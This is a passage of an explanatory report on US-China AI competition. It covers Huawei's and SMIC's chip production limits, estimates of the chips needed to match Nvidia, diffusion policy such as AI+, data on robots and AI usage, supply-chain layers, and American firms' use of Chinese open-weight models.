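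McGuire's point about machines is harder to answer. Chinese solar and battery firms could get the technology they needed, but the most advanced chips require EUV lithography, which prints circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC uses an older kind of machine and repeats the printing steps to make finer patterns. It has made 7-nanometer chips this way, which surprised many experts, but the method is inefficient and spoils many of the chips.

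Huawei's history supports McGuire. In 2019 it designed an AI chip, made by TSMC, that was on paper the most powerful in the world. After losing TSMC as a manufacturer, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, by McGuire's account, and the one it then produced was substantially worse. Losing foreign suppliers created a captive market for Huawei, but the company first fell several years behind.

### How many chips would China need?

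McGuire estimated what it would take for Huawei to match Nvidia's total output in 2027. He assumed that Nvidia would make 7–8 million chips that year. Going by the two companies' published plans, he put Nvidia's best chip at 26 times the performance of Huawei's:

7–8 million × 26 ≈ 182–208 million

Huawei would therefore need about 200 million chips. McGuire then converted this into wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. If 30% of the chips survive printing and 75% of those survive packaging, making 200 million finished chips would take about 11 million wafers. TSMC makes about 17 million wafers a year for all purposes.

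McGuire also assumed that AI chips would get only half of China's advanced capacity, with phone chips and other products taking the rest, but seems to have left this assumption out of the 11 million wafer figure. If the figure included it, each wafer used for AI chips would have to yield about 162 chips before losses, which is too many for a large AI chip. Without it, the number is about 81, which is plausible. Including the assumption would double the requirement to about 22 million wafers.

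Other assumptions make the task look harder than it may be:

- Every chip that either company makes is its best one. McGuire called this a simplification that is "probably not accurate".
- Raw processing performance is what counts. On memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, McGuire put Nvidia's lead at only four to eight times. Huawei would then need 28–64 million chips. Bandwidth is often the tighter limit for inference, as Thompson points out.
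- China has to match everything Nvidia sells worldwide. Matching the American share would take fewer chips, though McGuire put that share at well over half.
- Other Chinese chip designers contribute almost nothing.

None of these changes comes close to closing the gap. Bloomberg reported that Huawei would make about 600,000 Ascend AI chips in 2026, and even the lowest figure, 28 million, is about 47 times that.

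The calculation also assumes, in Huawei's favor, that the company can link any number of chips without losing performance. The result is weak evidence about whether China can build good models, because that takes far less compute than Nvidia sells worldwide. McGuire himself thought China might have enough compute for one serious AI company.

### What has changed since the projection

Huawei has moved faster than its 2025 plan. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 the company brought the training version of its Ascend 960 chip forward by three quarters. McGuire had expected China to match Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, only in the last quarter of 2027. If the 960 is the chip he had in mind, China will match the H100 in early 2027. The ratio of 26 stays the same, because it compares the same two chips.

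Production volume is the bigger problem, and the evidence on it supports McGuire's case better. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand. McGuire seems to have underestimated the other Chinese designers, since *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes Cambricon as set to dominate the market alongside Huawei. But most of these companies depend on the same factories. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. A new designer that gets a share of SMIC's output takes it from another designer, so China's total chip production hardly changes.

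Two other bottlenecks remain. Huawei has to find suppliers inside China for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. China also has no EUV machine in commercial use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Success would remove the strongest objection to the argument that chip controls backfire, but China would still be far from equipping a factory with reliable machines.

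The comparison with batteries doesn't hold, at least for now. Chinese battery makers could expand once the whitelist brought them orders, but Chinese AI chipmakers already have orders. When SMIC can't expand fast enough, extra demand mostly raises prices for AI developers. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing's own import limits account for some of that increase.

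Thompson's warning looks stronger for software than for manufacturing, since writing software doesn't require the banned machines. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The more that Chinese developers have to work with Ascend, the sooner its software could become a real alternative to CUDA.

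### Why the model gap doesn't settle the question

Chinese AI models are close behind American ones despite the chip shortage. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

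Chinese developers have had several ways around the controls, so a three-month gap doesn't prove that the controls have failed. One is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". One US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation explains much of the narrowing, the gap is weaker evidence about Chinese chips.

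Chinese companies have also used a lot of foreign hardware. They have rented chips in overseas data centers, bought Nvidia chips legally and obtained others through intermediaries. Even some of Huawei's chips were made abroad. TSMC produced many of the processors in Huawei's Ascend 910B, and Huawei got them illegally, according to McGuire.

Thompson thought it reasonable to credit the chip ban for some of the efficient methods that made DeepSeek's models so cheap in early 2025. But American companies can copy the methods DeepSeek publishes, so these methods may not give China a lasting advantage.

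The new rule on remote access could provide better evidence. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue doing so. If many Chinese developers lose their rented chips and the gap then widens, that would suggest that foreign compute had kept it smaller.

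## Could China put AI to use faster than the United States?

China could plausibly put AI to use faster than the United States in factories and robots, where it already has the suppliers and customers. For office work and software, the United States has far more compute to run AI models, and the data conflict on which country's people use them more.

The argument for China is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. Chinese firms invented neither the solar cell nor the lithium battery, but China built its lead in both by making and using them at scale. If AI follows the same course, the country that puts cheap, adequate models into the most factories, vehicles and offices may gain more than the one with the best models.

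### From electric cars to robots

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) explains why success in one Chinese industry tends to help the next. State support for an industry leaves behind an "industrial commons" of suppliers, engineers and infrastructure that other industries can use.

China's electric-car industry can help its makers of humanoid robots. Carmakers' orders for batteries, motors and sensors let suppliers build in volume and cut their costs. Humanoid robots need many of the same kinds of parts, so robot makers can buy from experienced suppliers nearby. Chinese electric-car makers are also moving into humanoid robots, according to New Kerala's *US Study Warns*, a news summary of the Commission's findings. If the robots work in car factories, they make cars cheaper and produce data for training better robots.

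Chinese companies make up an estimated 63% of the humanoid robot supply chain, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026. But the robots can't yet do enough to complete the loop. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects explosive growth only after breakthroughs in software.

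The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued in an August 2026 brief that American AI companies had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was collecting factory and business data that web crawlers cannot reach. The Commission thought this data might give China an edge in robot software, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a critical Chinese account of the brief. The Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that efficient open models reduce the compute needed for deployment, so chip controls may not stop China from building up this data. The data's value depends on whether lessons from one setting, such as a factory, carry over to another. They carry over more easily for driving on public roads than for specialized machinery.

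### Has China been good at diffusion?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding agrees that diffusion matters most but doubts that China is good at it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, when it spreads through many industries. Spreading it this way requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each workplace. Japan led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

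In separate work on China's "diffusion deficit", Ding found that China ranked much higher on innovation than on how widely its businesses used new technology. For example, Chinese firms had been slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software.

Ding's data come from before the current wave of AI, and China has adopted some technologies very quickly. About half the new cars sold in China are now electric or plug-in hybrid. But a driver can use an electric car much like their old one, while a company often has to reorganize its work and clean up its records before AI becomes very useful. China's record with cars and solar panels is therefore better evidence about AI that comes inside a finished product, such as a robot or a car, than about AI that a business has to fit into its operations.

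### The AI+ targets

Beijing's main diffusion policy is "AI+", which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It promotes AI in industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. The targets are for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. (Rhodium Group dates the second target to 2029, but the State Council's text has 2030.)

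These targets are much harder to check than the Green Book's sales goal for vehicles. If a phone with a built-in AI assistant counts, China could pass 70% without much change in how people work. In US Census Bureau surveys at the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms said they used AI in their business, which is a stricter test than owning a smart device.

The more concrete supporting policies include a program for wireless factory networks, which the industry ministry began in late 2024 in ten cities with large manufacturing or port operations. The ministry's directory of factories with private 5G networks, published in September 2025, lists more than 560 industrial uses. These projects give suppliers their first customers, as city fleets did for electric car makers.

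### Who uses more AI today?

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts factory robots. Microsoft has estimated how many people use generative AI in each country, and Rhodium Group has compiled download figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

| Measure | China | United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | About 295,000 | About 34,000 | New factory robots, with or without modern AI |
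| Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2023 | 470 | 295 | Robots in use, divided by an estimate of the workforce |
| Working-age people using generative AI, late 2025 | About 16% | About 28% | Microsoft's estimate, based on its own usage data |
| Model downloads from Hugging Face, 2025 | Over 2 billion (41%) | About 1.6 billion (31%) | Downloads worldwide, by the developer's country |

China installs almost nine industrial robots for every one installed in the United States. The figure for robots per worker is much less reliable. China had about 1.76 million industrial robots in 2023, so a density of 470 per 10,000 workers implies a manufacturing workforce of only 37 million. Broader counts put the workforce at 100 million or more, which would reduce the density to about 175 or less, well below the American figure. Most industrial robots also repeat programmed movements, so a factory can have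 many of them and still use little AI.

Estimates of how many people in China use AI conflict. Microsoft's estimate may miss many users of Chinese chatbots because its products are less common in China. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. That share is more than twice Microsoft's estimate for China and higher than its estimate for the United States. Neither figure measures how much people use AI or whether it makes them more productive.

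### Eight layers of the AI supply chain

Rhodium Group compared China with a "G7+" bloc of the United States, the other G7 countries, the rest of the EU, and partners such as South Korea and Taiwan. Rhodium's index scores each side from 0 to 4 on its market share for each product, then averages the scores. For chips, it first averages the product scores within equipment, materials and fabrication, then averages those three results.

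| Layer | Verdict | Supporting detail |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | Leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | Could power more than twice the data centers projected for the US in 2030, if both used US hardware |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometers is over 11 times Huawei and SMIC's at 7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | US firms outspent Chinese firms 10 to 1 on data centers in 2025 |
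| AI models | Parity | Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 3 to 14 months |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | China matches the G7+ in global sales of mobile network radio equipment |
| Connected devices | China dominant | 47% of smartphone exports and 67% of laptop and tablet exports in 2023 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | The layer where companies sell AI to its final users |

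The index measures who supplies each layer, so it provides little direct evidence of who uses AI. China could make most of the world's robots and sell them abroad, or run its economy on imported software. Averaging market shares also obscures the importance of individual products. The market for EUV machines is small, but a country without them struggles to make advanced chips. The index also compares China with a whole bloc. The United States alone would look weaker in several layers, including chips, where it depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

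### Power, magnets and batteries

China's lead in solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles can help its AI directly, even if AI develops very differently from the way solar panels did. Data centers need electricity, and robots need batteries and motors.

Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centers equipped with American hardware. Chinese hardware is less efficient. Huawei's flagship system, built on its Ascend 910C chips, needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing work, so the same electricity would do the work of only about 110 gigawatts:

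280 ÷ 2.5 = 112

Even so, Rhodium Group concludes that China will have enough power to match total American compute in 2030, if it can get the chips. In the near term, most of the spare power would come from coal plants. China has been adding roughly 100 gigawatts of them a year, and they mostly run less than half the time. Solar and wind would add cheaper electricity when the weather allows.

Magnets give China more leverage. Electric-car motors, robots and chipmaking tools use neodymium magnets, nearly all of which contain dysprosium or terbium. China refines almost all of the world's supply of both elements. In October 2025 Beijing announced that even foreign-made magnets would need a Chinese export license if they contained as little as 0.1% of either element from China. It then postponed the rule for a year under a trade truce with the United States. A new rare-earth mine outside China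 takes about eight years to develop, so other countries can't replace China's supply quickly.

In normal trade, cheap Chinese batteries and motors help American robot makers as well as Chinese ones, just as Waymo benefits from Chinese-built vans. Chinese firms still have an advantage because their suppliers are close by, so they can change a design faster. They would gain a much larger advantage only if Beijing withheld the parts, but Chinese suppliers would then lose sales and their customers would have a reason to pay for alternatives.

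### Wide use also takes compute

Chip controls can limit how widely China uses AI, as well as its ability to build frontier models, because running even cheaper models for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15%. According to Stan (2026), *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*, the Commission's 2026 annual report still calls the gap "substantial" and attributes it largely to US export controls.

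How much the chip shortage matters depends on the kind of AI. A robot or car can run much of its software on a modest chip inside the machine. It also needs many older chips for jobs such as controlling motors, perhaps 1,000 in a humanoid robot. China produced 40% of the world's supply of these older chips in 2025. AI agents that do long office tasks mostly need large data centers, so Rhodium Group sees the chip shortage as a serious obstacle to AI+ itself.

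Better software can make up for some of the shortage. The Chinese developer MiniMax says its new M4 model is 55 times as efficient overall as its system two months earlier, partly because the model ignores almost all of the stored text at each step. But *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, rated M4 only 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

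### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese open-weight models have spread well beyond China. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months studying American companies' use of these models, focusing on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They found that companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. Rhodium Group reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its AI spending through five changes, including sending engineers' requests to Chinese models by default.

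Nobody knows how common this is. The House investigators found much of the use hard to track, since a company can download a model, modify it and build it into a product under another name. Hugging Face download counts are a poor measure of use because a user may download a model many times or never run it. The counts also leave out the leading American models, which are closed.

The committee's chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove it. Rhodium Group thinks this kind of dependence is harder to create with models, because many companies already run several at once and can switch between them. The chairmen write in their foreword that replacing a model can take "months of work", compared with years for network equipment. That evidence supports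 Rhodium Group's view, although companies that don't know they are using a Chinese model can't replace it.

Free models also spread the gains from Chinese AI to other countries. When an American company uses a Chinese model to cut its costs, the United States gains from the adoption, and the Chinese developer may earn nothing. Solar manufacturers were at least paid for their panels, even if the price was too low to make a profit. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, leading Chinese AI developers are losing a lot of money, and state funds and subsidized compute help them stay in business. The losses resemble those from the price wars in solar and cars, but AI developers also have to keep paying to develop new models.

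Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a paid license. Beijing may also restrict access. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promoted Chinese open-source models to the world while regulators were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones (Tan 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that by November the government had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier models. Higher prices or tighter access would weaken the main reasons foreigners use Chinese models.

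### If foreign markets close

Rhodium Group argues that China can turn its AI strategy into lasting commercial gains only if other countries keep buying its devices and networks. Otherwise, China's factories could have too few customers.

Electric cars show how quickly foreign governments can restrict Chinese imports. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100%, and Canada imposed a 100% surtax. The European Union added duties of up to 35.3% to its usual 10% tariff because it judged Chinese subsidies unfair. But these barriers have not stopped exports. BYD's overseas sales have grown rapidly in 2026, and in January Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a tariff of 6.1%.

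Mobile networks may be a better guide to AI than solar panels, batteries or electric vehicles, because governments worry about spying and sabotage as well as lost jobs. Beijing reportedly told Chinese carriers to reserve at least 70% of their 4G equipment orders for Huawei and ZTE, and over 90% for 5G. Many rich countries later restricted the two firms, but Huawei and ZTE have still made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018.

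AI products could meet similar restrictions. The Commission has recommended independent security checks and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses in the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Developing countries have less reason to refuse cheap equipment. By 2030, Southeast Asia, India and other markets outside the two blocs should have more 5G subscriptions than China and the G7+ combined.

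Closed foreign markets would hurt Chinese suppliers more than Chinese users. A factory in Guangdong can use an AI-powered robot to become more productive whether or not anyone abroad buys the same model, though the robot will cost more if its maker has to recover its development costs from Chinese customers alone.
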